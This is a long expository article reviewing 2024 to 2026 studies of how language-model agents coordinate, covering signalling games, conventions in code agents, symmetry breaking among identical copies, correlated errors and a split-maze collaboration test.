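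One reason may be that the safe move loses 5 immediately, and the researchers found the agents strongly averse to taking such a loss. To avoid it, an agent has to believe that its signal will work, and a capable model can easily argue that it will.

### Telling a model that its partner is identical

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded when paired with itself in Cat and Dog because it consistently used the light to signal a cat. This suggests that two instances of a model can earn 10 if the model always defaults to the same convention. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt telling each player that its partner was an identical instance of the same language model in a different role.

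GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could only guess, and the expected reward from a guess fell to zero. Leaving the wall in place would have made sense if GPT-5.2 had used the light to show which animal it saw, since a reliable signal earns twice the reward of removing the wall.

Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less cautious when they knew their partner was identical. Both had removed the wall in more than 95% of cases when they saw a dog, but now did so about half the time. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of declining. Knowing that the partner was a copy made the models more confident but did not give them a stable convention, because they could not predict what they themselves would do in the partner's role.

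### The pull of words and order

Rewording Cat and Dog changed how several models played it, even though the rewards stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game at once.

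Code agents most often based their conventions on the order of the words. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" because both came first in a list. Others treated "off" and "on" as the computer values 0 and 1, which put "off" first and so paired it with "cat". Alphabetical order can also give different results in different languages, since *cat* comes before *dog* in English but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German.

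The programs averaged 9.75 in self-play but −0.51 when paired with programs by different models. When the same model wrote both programs independently, the results depended on the model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs earned the full 10 together and GPT-5.2's earned 9.54, but Claude Opus 4.5's earned −7.5.

Sensible rules can clash in Ad-Hoc Conventions, a repeated version of the game. It has ten rounds and replaces the animals with blue and red levers, and the light with a square and a circle. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the square with blue because the prompt listed each of them first in its pair. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the names alphabetically and matched the circle with blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the correct lever in the first round and then used the square for "same as last time". Each approach worked when both players used it, but pairs of different models averaged about 25 points in total, half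 of the 50 that players earn by revealing the lever every time.

Alphabetical order can also help. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal it by playing A or C, or play B for a safe reward of 8. Using A for card 1 and C for card 2 works exactly as well as the reverse, so an algorithm that ignores the actions' names has to play B. Nearly all the language models' programs used alphabetical order, a focal point in Schelling's sense, and programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 together, compared with 8 for playing safe.

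The same habit failed in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs favour the opposite code (A for card 2 and C for card 1). Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. Programs by different models averaged 6.5, less than the 8 available from playing safe. In another game, Hayler and colleagues offered one lever with a slightly higher reward, 1.01, and another with a big red arrow. Either would be a good focal point on its own, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

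Text agents did much better in Hint–Guess, where the meaning of a hint comes from the cards. One player knows which card in the partner's hand is the target, and points to it by showing a card from their own hand. If no card matches exactly, the player can show one with the same letter or number, and can rely on the partner to rule out cards for which a clearer hint was available. The text agents scored about as well as people, who average 0.75 out of 1, and usually gave the hints that people would give. Code agents often ignored the resemblance between cards and instead sorted both hands and matched cards by position. Language models can use shared meaning to cooperate with a stranger, but when writing a general program they often replaced it with an arbitrary convention.

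### Nine games and a shared set of principles

Because of the cost, Hayler and colleagues tested only two models, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, as text agents in all nine of the games below, pairing each model with itself. They considered both models' failure rates high in seven of the nine. They wanted rates near zero because the games are so simple, so some of the rates they called high were modest, such as Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions. In Permuted Levers, one of the two exceptions, a game counts as a failure only if the players never match in ten rounds, and the two models matched in only about six and seven rounds on average.

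The table gives the percentage of games that failed, first without and then with written principles the researchers propose as a remedy.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Choose between a signal and a safe option | 53 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build up a signal over ten rounds | 4 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Do the same when the sender cannot see the signal it sends | 8 → 4 | 14 → 2 |
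| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one code that always earns 10 | 23 → 5 | 10 → 18 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equal codes and a safe option | 21 → 3 | 20 → 13 |
| Brittle Bridge | Take turns on a bridge that breaks under two players | 14 → 30 | 10 → 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who goes first through a bottleneck | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Matrix Game | Pick the same one of several equal pairs | 34 → 3 | 22 → 16 |
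| Permuted Levers | Match levers that each player sees in a different order | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

The remedy is a short text that independent developers could agree to put in their agents' instructions. Hayler and colleagues call it a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different, equivalent signal would work as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, using the light fails this check because its two meanings are interchangeable, while removing the wall passes.

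Unlike instructions that state the convention, the principles never mention a cat or a light, so the agent still has to work out how they apply. With these principles, every pair of text agents chose the safe 5 in Cat and Dog. In a later comparison of four models in all sixteen combinations of roles, every pairing again earned exactly 5. Worked examples from three other games produced less reliable results. The models could therefore recognise an arbitrary convention when instructed to look for one, which suggests that they lacked the habit of looking more than the ability to recognise one.

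Code agents gained less from the principles. Programs written by different models averaged 4.46 in Cat and Dog with the principles and −0.51 without them, but the principles helped little in most other games. The programs followed the principles in the main case but went wrong in situations the code did not cover.

The principles can also make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players can safely establish a convention during the game because they find out after each round whether a signal worked. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged a reward of 95.8 in this game without the principles. With them, it revealed the lever in every round, which reduced its failure rate from 4% to zero but also reduced its reward to 50. In Brittle Bridge, some pairs stopped altogether, each player waiting for the other to step onto the bridge, because a rule against arbitrary roles gives neither player a reason to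 go first.

Hayler and colleagues consider it better for agents to be too cautious than to be confidently mismatched. This is reasonable when a mistake could cause serious harm, as with two cars on a narrow road. It is less convincing for a long office task, where two agents can recover from an early mistake and then benefit from the convention for months.

The researchers also had a language model search for better principles by repeatedly rewriting candidate texts and keeping those that helped independently written programs work together. The winning text is an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It is about a third as long as the handwritten version and gave Grok better results as a text agent. Neither text helped in a small version of Hanabi with a maximum score of 9, where players still disagreed about what a hint implied. In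 one game, Gemini hinted at all of GPT-5.2's ones to point out a new, playable card. GPT-5.2 assumed every hinted card was playable, played an older, useless one, and lost the game.

### Newer models that test and revise

Chirra and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a paper dated 30 November 2026. Two of its four researchers, Chirra and Jakob Foerster, also took part in the earlier study. They gave newer models a standard programming environment, in which a model can spend up to two hours writing a program, running it and revising it based on the result. The finished program then plays without further help from the model.

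During those two hours, the model could test its program only in self-play, never with a program from another run. The instructions said that the real aim was a high score with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. Each run's prompt had the same content but different wording, so that two programs could not match merely by following the same phrasing.

In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare and deliver a dish, but only one of them can see the recipe. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the "grounded" kitchens, pressing a button shows the recipe to the other cook but deducts 5 points. In the "demo cook" kitchens, the informed cook can start the dish so that the other sees what to add. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to develop a signal during play, learning from the outcome of each delivery. In Yokai, players look privately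 at face-down cards, move them and give hints until all cards of the same colour are connected. The third game, Hanabi, is the card game described earlier and has a maximum score of 25.

The table gives each method's self-play score, followed by the cross-play score between its independent runs. For each game, it shows the earlier method with the best cross-play score.

| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
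|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, demo cook, simple | 170 / 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Overcooked V2, demo cook, wide | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Overcooked V2, grounded, simple | 64 / 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Overcooked V2, grounded, ring | 82 / 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Overcooked V2, test-time, simple | 4 / 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Overcooked V2, test-time, wide | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
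| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 / 0.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 8.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.5 / 24.4 | 19.7 / 19.4 | 20.6 / 19.5 |

In most rows of the table, the new programs did almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with themselves. But in the simple test-time kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play earned 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs. In Yokai with nine cards and imperfect memory, both models in the table exceeded the human score of 5.7, though that score is only a rough guide to how well people play because it comes from 25 games.

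Chirra and colleagues also found that programs written by different models did better together than separate runs of the best earlier method did with each other, in every tested version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai. This is good evidence that the programs did not depend on habits peculiar to one model. The best mixed pair came from the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The code shows how some of them did this. In one test-time kitchen, a GPT-6 Astra program put markers on a counter and recorded which ingredient the partner added after each signal. It reused signals that had worked and tried another if the partner did nothing. A Claude Fable 5.1 program considered 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner was sending no useful signal. During development, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote imitation partners with other habits and tested its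 program against them. Neither program needed to guess the right convention at the start, because each could learn from a mismatch and correct it.

#### The effect of model strength

Weaker models did much worse. When paired with each other, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 8 and 4 in the two test-time kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra's scored 155 and 177. In Yokai with 16 cards, Luna scored zero. Chirra and colleagues conclude that their best results are currently limited to the most capable models. These results support the first answer more clearly than anything in Cat and Dog.

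A further test complicates that support. When the researchers told the models to aim only for the highest self-play score, stronger models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores also grew. Greater ability had helped the models cooperate with strangers when they were instructed to prepare for them, but without a reason to avoid private conventions, it made them better at devising them.

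#### Had the models seen the games before?

Testing models on published games is a problem because the solutions may have been in their training data. Chirra and colleagues therefore questioned the models about the six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of them or explain how to coordinate in them, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Two Claude models named all six, but none of the four models tested could reproduce a kitchen's layout exactly.

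The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In the first, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while standard self-play training scored 90 and 31. In the second, the programs scored 81 and 77, while standard training scored 80 and 36. Together, these checks make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation. More general shared knowledge, such as common ways to write a program that takes turns, could still have had an influence, which the researchers did not try to measure.

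#### Why Hanabi went less well

Specialised training methods still did better in Hanabi, scoring above 24 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to write a program that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints. A neural network can learn to do this over billions of moves.

However, most trained agents did badly with Will-Hanabi, a program that plays by written conventions popular with human players. The best trained agent scored 5.56 with it. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with no description of those conventions and 20.25 with one. Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with itself, so the description closed most of the gap.

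This result favours the third answer, but the weaker models show that a shared rule helps only agents that can carry it out. When GPT-5.6 Luna received the same description, the cross-play score between its programs fell from 13.19 to 0.93, apparently because it could not turn the conventions into a working program.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways, and Chirra and colleagues provide some evidence on two of them. They asked three models to write a program in a single step, as in the earlier study, and compared these programs with ones the models had revised. In the wide demo-cook kitchen, the single-step programs of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 7, 76 and 186 in cross-play. GPT-6 Astra's single-step programs beat the best earlier trained method in nine of ten games. Better models therefore account for much of the improvement.

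Revision also raised the cross-play score above that of single-step writing in 25 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 69 to 155 in the simple test-time kitchen. Programming tools alone were not enough, since a first attempt with the tools but no feedback beat single-step writing in only eight of the 30 comparisons.

Wording the prompts differently makes a match harder, because two programs cannot rely on the same phrases or word order. The different wording is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores, and if anything the comparison understates the improvement.

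The remaining difference is the size of the games, which may matter more than it seems. Overcooked V2 is harder to play than Cat and Dog, but players can recover from mistakes. Cat and Dog ends at the first mismatch, while a game of Overcooked V2 lasts 400 steps, so a cook can misread a signal, deliver the wrong dish, lose 20 points and still learn what the signal meant.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results show that a newer model is not the whole explanation. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it gave up points for certainty in at most 11% of cases. In the simple grounded kitchen, where a cook can also give up 5 points to give its partner information that needs no interpretation, the programs it wrote in a single step scored 130 with each other. Since the model was the same and the programs were not revised, the contrast must come from the game or from writing a whole program instead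 of choosing one move.

One experiment could separate these causes by taking a single small game, such as Cat and Dog, and varying one thing at a time: an older or newer model, one move or a whole program, a program with or without revision, one round or ten, and prompts with the same or different word order. The one-round version would be especially informative because self-play favours the wrong choice there. A private signal earns 10 in self-play and removing the wall earns 5, so a model that relies on its test results will choose the signal. If the newest models still write programs that remove the wall, they must be reasoning about strangers, as the first answer predicts. If they succeed only over ten rounds, they are good at repairing a mismatch but will remain unreliable wherever they can't recover from a first mistake.

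## Does it help that the systems are copies of one model?

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice, because they apply the same weights to similar prompts. This helps when they have to match, as in the lever game, but hurts when they have to differ. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that stand between two charging bays and need one each. If both decide at the same moment by the same method, both go left or both go right.

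Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues measured both effects in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026). They told 13 models that the other player ran the same model, then had pairs of instances play one-round games without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. Zero was the result of the game's least rewarding symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players follow the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it alone. Several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above zero in games that reward matching choices but below −0.5 in games that reward different choices. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both.

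The player numbers may have helped the stronger models. One instance was Player 1 and the other was Player 2, and a model can use these numbers to decide who takes which option. The experiment also had no pairs of strangers for comparison, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the instances knew they were copies. In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues found that this knowledge made coordination worse.

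### Why identical systems get stuck

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no single program lets identical computers in a ring of any size choose one leader in a finite time. Itai and Rodeh recount her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. All four run the same program from the same starting state, and each passes messages to its neighbour. Computers on opposite sides of the ring therefore receive the same messages at the same time and stay in the same state. If one concludes that it is the leader, so does the one opposite, so the ring either ends up with two leaders or never decides.

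Exchanging messages doesn't help break the tie, because identical computers send the same messages. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* proves a similar result for rings in which messages take an unpredictable time to arrive. A delay may break the tie by chance, but no program can rely on it.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that the theory of computer networks also applies to teams of language models, whose members work from local information, act at the same time, exchange messages and make errors. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much their choices vary. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values produce more variation.

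### Breaking ties at random

Randomness removes the obstacle that Angluin found. Suppose two copies steer robots that meet in a narrow passage, and in each round each copy independently goes or yields with equal probability. A round succeeds when one robot goes and the other yields. This happens in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so the robots need two rounds on average.

Itai and Rodeh use the same idea to choose a leader from a larger group. If *a* computers remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, the same computers try again. Two computers need two rounds on average, as in the passage, and even a very large ring needs only about 2.44.

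Giving every copy a different job is much harder. If four copies each pick one of four tasks at random, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, and each copy has its own task in only 4! = 24 of them, a probability of 9.4%. For ten copies and ten tasks, the probability is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that copies can't improve on these odds by favouring some tasks over others, as long as they all choose independently and with the same probabilities. For *N* copies and *K* tasks, the highest possible chance that no two choose the same task is (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). Copies can always match, however, if they are all certain to choose the same task.

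The odds improve if the copies can try again. Suppose a copy keeps its task if no other copy chose it. On average, nearly four of the ten copies then keep their tasks in the first round, and the others choose among the remaining tasks. For this to work, each copy must be able to see which tasks the others hold.

### Names, roles and different views

Yuan and colleagues tested copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on DivvyBench, a task in which two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. In the dividing version, an agent collects a target only if the other agent chooses a different one. In the matching version, the agents collect a target only if both choose it. One agent had the label "Leader" and the other "Follower". When told only to take the most useful action, the pairs completed 97% of the matching games but 41% of the dividing games.

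Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised success to 73% in the dividing games, where the copies have to choose differently, but lowered it to 87% in the matching games. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the matching games but only about 30% of the time in the dividing games. Prediction is unreliable when copies have to differ because if one expects its double to take the red ball and so takes the blue one, the double does the same and also takes blue, making the prediction wrong.

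The researchers' method, Theory of Scene, instructs each agent to work out what each target requires of the team, divide the work accordingly and take the share that goes with its role. With these instructions, the pairs completed 99% of the dividing games and all of the matching games. However, the method needs something that distinguishes the agents. At temperature zero, agents with identical descriptions completed only 0.7% of the dividing games. Naming the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 93%, and naming them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Randomness helped much less than names did. At higher temperatures, agents with identical descriptions completed only 11% to 13% of the dividing games.

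These results partly support the view that cooperation comes from outside rules, since the agents needed both a label and an instruction to use it. But nobody told them which targets belonged to the leader, and both agents worked out the same division on their own.

Copies also behave differently when they see different things. In one test, Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order. Agents told simply to take the most useful action then completed 95% of the dividing games and none of the matching games, because each tended to choose the target at the top of its own list. Agents using Theory of Scene still completed 99% of the dividing games and 93% of the matching games, often because they sorted the targets' names alphabetically instead of following their own lists. Copies in real use have often read different files, so a developer can't assume that they will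 choose alike.

Order of arrival can break ties too. If copies request work from a shared list that processes one request at a time, the first copy to send a request gets the first task and the next copy gets a different one.

### Can groups of copies organise themselves?

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copies of one model can find a tie-breaker by themselves. It placed 3, 5 or 11 copies in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. In a ring with an odd number of copies, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the best possible result is one clash. If all the copies start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a clash, they clash again in the other colour, and this can go on for ever.

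Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano made almost no progress. Copies of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, noticed the pattern, and some began to wait a turn before switching, which ended the loop. In a small follow-up, copies of GPT-5.1 used their identification numbers to decide who should switch. The weaker models also had such numbers in their prompts, so the difference was the ability to recognise how to use them. This supports the view that cooperation comes with general ability. A simple program that switched colour with a fixed 30% probability still came closer to the best result than o3 did, although it was less stable. The model o3-mini, which had failed by itself, escaped the loop in two of three trials when the researchers gave it o3's notes.

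*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested copies that could communicate. Each copy had a unique name and could exchange messages with its neighbours in a network of 4, 8 or 16 agents for a fixed number of rounds. In the consensus task, all agents had to choose the same number, 0 or 1. In leader election, exactly one had to call itself the leader. In colouring, neighbours had to join different groups. The table shows the percentage of networks that succeeded, meaning the result was correct across the whole network.

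| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 86 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 69 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 62 |

Consensus was the easiest task for every model, as one would expect if copies tend to choose alike. The better models also did well at leader election, where a single rule about names can determine the leader. Colouring requires breaking many ties at once, and it looked even harder because a network counted as solved only if every neighbouring pair was in different groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated 96% of pairs but solved only 62% of networks.

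The transcripts show copies making conflicting choices even while they talk. In one network, several Gemini 2.5 Pro agents saw that too many of them had chosen Group 2, and many then proposed Group 3 at the same time. In another, agents built on OpenAI's o4-mini used priority numbers to decide who would choose first, but two of them picked the same number, 17.

Success generally fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and it almost never succeeded with 100. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because one mistake fails the whole network and larger networks have more chances for one. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better. No team combined different models, so the tests can't show whether copies of one model cooperate better than different models do.

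#### Conventions that arise through repetition

Copies with no shared convention can develop one if they meet often enough. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same one and losing 50 if not. An agent remembered its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

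Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, copies of Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of first meetings, which is not significantly different from half. By the third meeting, the share had risen to 56.3% because of how agents reacted to their earlier meetings. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time, whereas an agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents that had come to favour M then drew others towards it in later meetings. A developer who tested a single copy without any history would miss this bias.

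To test how stable the conventions were, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. Because all copies of a model share the same preference, a few agents can overturn a convention that goes against it, but a convention that matches it may be very hard to change.

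### Shared mistakes

Developers also use several copies to check an answer, and here sameness is mostly a disadvantage. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If three voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when they judge independently, but only 80% of the time when they are copies that always give the same answer.

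*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. The formula is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* measures how strongly their answers agree. In teams of 30 agents from three model families, *ρ* on a set of hard questions was 0.879 within a family and 0.834 between families. By the formula, 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.13 independent agents at the first value and about 1.19 at the second. Using models from different families would therefore add very little on these questions.

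Agreement between models is harmful only when both are wrong, so it is more useful to know how often they agree in those cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for pairs of different models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues, different models will become less useful as second opinions, and their advantage over copies will shrink.

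Differences between models still help with some tasks. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that the scores of different companies' models rose and fell together on a route-planning task but tended to move in opposite directions on a molecule-design task. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), teams of two highly diverse agents outperformed teams of 16 identical ones. A mixed team may also do better because it includes a better model, so that comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of diversity.

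#### Does a copy catch a copy's mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark other models' answers. The marking model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, often especially those from its own company. By the same logic, a copy that gave identical answers would get full marks. Sampling at a higher temperature may not help much, since Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's outputs for a task stayed very similar at different temperatures.

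Copies can catch each other's mistakes when they have something to check an answer against. In one AgentsNet run, four o4-mini agents had to choose coordinators, and in the last round one wrongly announced that the other three were not directly linked. Two accepted this, although earlier messages contradicted it. The third noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan, but by then the team had no common answer. In another run, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had received the plans of two neighbours, so it could see that both intended to join the same group, and it warned them. A developer who wants copies to check each other should therefore give the checker its own evidence, such as a test to run, instead of only asking for a second opinion.

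### Copies against equally able strangers

An experiment that compares pairs of copies with pairs of different models has to control for each model's ability. It needs two copies of model A, two copies of model B, and a mixed pair with one of each. If being copies helps, the two copy pairs should do better on average than the mixed pair.

Yuan and colleagues report figures that allow this comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average success rate of the two copy pairs, and the second is the success rate of the mixed pair.

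| Instruction to the agents | Dividing targets (%) | Matching targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 45 / 53 | 98 / 99 |
| Choose what stands out | 41 / 65 | 64 / 58 |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 76 / 87 | 79 / 77 |
| Predict the partner's action | 70 / 79 | 93 / 97 |
| Infer the partner's intention | 66 / 85 | 86 / 91 |
| Test hypotheses about the partner | 71 / 83 | 79 / 75 |
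| Theory of Scene | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

In this task, being copies clearly hurt the agents when they had to divide the targets and did not clearly help when they had to match. In dividing, strangers did better than copies under every instruction except Theory of Scene, where both nearly always succeeded. In matching, copies did better under three instructions and worse under three. Each success rate has a margin of error of several percentage points, so the small differences in matching mean little.

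The likely reason is that both models saw the same list and tended to start at the top, so different models could match as easily as copies. A harder test would remove such focal points by using unfamiliar symbols and showing them to each agent in a different order. If copies then matched more often than mixed pairs, their advantage wouldn't depend on habits most models share.

Experimenters should also tell some copies that their partner is a copy and others that it is an equally able stranger. If copies did better only when they knew their partner was a copy, they would be using that knowledge to predict each other, which is the kind of understanding Ngo expects of them. If they did equally well either way, similar habits would be enough to explain the result.

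Shared memory could also produce an advantage that looks like the effect of shared weights. A comment on *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes between systems that are bit-for-bit identical, systems that branched off from a common memory, and systems that share only their weights. A copy that branches off halfway through a task knows everything the original had learned by then. A fair experiment would therefore give a different model a full record of the work so far. If that model then did as well as the copy, a developer could get the same benefit from any capable model by keeping good notes.

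## Can copies that each hold part of the information work it out by talking?

Copies that have read different files can tell each other what they know, but a message helps only if the reader understands it as the writer meant it. This requires grounding, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how well copies of a model manage it.

### How people make sure they understand each other

In a 1991 chapter on human conversation, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding as something that speaker and listener do together. The listener gives evidence of understanding what the speaker said, for example by nodding, saying "mm-hm" or replying appropriately. They move on when both believe they understand each other well enough for their present purpose. How much evidence they need depends on that purpose, so a pilot repeats a controller's instruction back, while friends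 choosing a film can tolerate some vagueness.

Clark and Brennan pointed out that grounding takes more effort in some media than in others. People who write to each other can't point at a map or notice a puzzled look, as two people at a table can, although they can reread what the other wrote. Language models that exchange text are in the same position. They have to send a message even to say "mm-hm", and neither can see what its partner is looking at. A fitting reply from a language model may also be weaker evidence of understanding than one from a person, because a model can write a fluent answer to a question it has misread.

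An open channel therefore allows two agents to check what they mean, but doesn't make them do it.

### Half a maze each

In the 1980s the psychologists Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson had pairs of people talk their way through mazes. They found that partners tended to settle on one way of describing positions, because each followed the other's last description. Davidson and colleagues adapted the task for language models in *The Collaboration Gap*, which tests 32 models from ten companies.

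Each maze is a six-by-six grid of text symbols in which about 30% of the cells are walls. The route from start to goal typically takes seven to nine steps. Two agents each receive a copy of the maze with half the cells hidden by question marks, but together the two copies show the whole maze. The agents then talk for up to 50 turns. They can make only one move at a time, and both must agree on it. They must use a code word to announce that they have reached the goal, but can otherwise talk however they like.

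Afterwards another model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the route. Some pairs number rows from zero and others from one, and some start at the bottom instead of the top, so the researchers check each route under many numbering schemes and keep the best result. An unusual scheme doesn't lower a pair's score as long as both partners use it.

The researchers count solved mazes and also score partial progress. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, their score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that ends up further away than it started scores below zero.

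The researchers ran each model 100 times in each of three conditions to separate its ability to collaborate from its ability to solve mazes. In the first, one agent sees the whole maze. In the second, one agent receives both half-maps, so any loss in performance compared with the first condition comes from having to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model receive one half-map each. Together they have the same information as the agent in the second condition, so any further loss should come from having to work together.

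About half the models solved nearly every maze when they could see the whole map. Splitting the map in half significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, and working with a copy lowered the scores of nearly all of them. Conversations usually lasted 20 to 40 messages, and the pairs that failed had rarely run out of turns.

| Model | Mazes solved with a copy (%) | Average score with a copy |
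|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 66 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4 | 0.36 |
| Grok 3 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 0.48 |

Performance fell most for *distilled* models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues suspect that current distillation methods lose more than rare facts. They note that Grok 3 mini, which its developer reportedly built for its size instead of distilling it, did far better than the larger Grok 3. But Grok 3 mini also reasons at length before it answers, and reasoning models generally did better in this test, so the comparison doesn't show that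 distillation caused the larger drops.

Two features of the test may make the gap look larger than it is. A single agent proposes a complete route and can then review it, while a pair commits to each move as soon as both agree, and the game ends if they step into a wall. Some of the loss may come from moving one step at a time, which a single agent might also find hard. The instructions also tell every agent to hurry because the game is timed. Haste probably hurts a pair more, since checking what a partner means takes extra messages.

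### One pair of numbers, two different cells

A failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how both partners can miss a misunderstanding. Their maze had five rows and five columns, with the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). The first copy described its map in coordinates, giving the row before the column without saying so. The second copy took the first number as the column.

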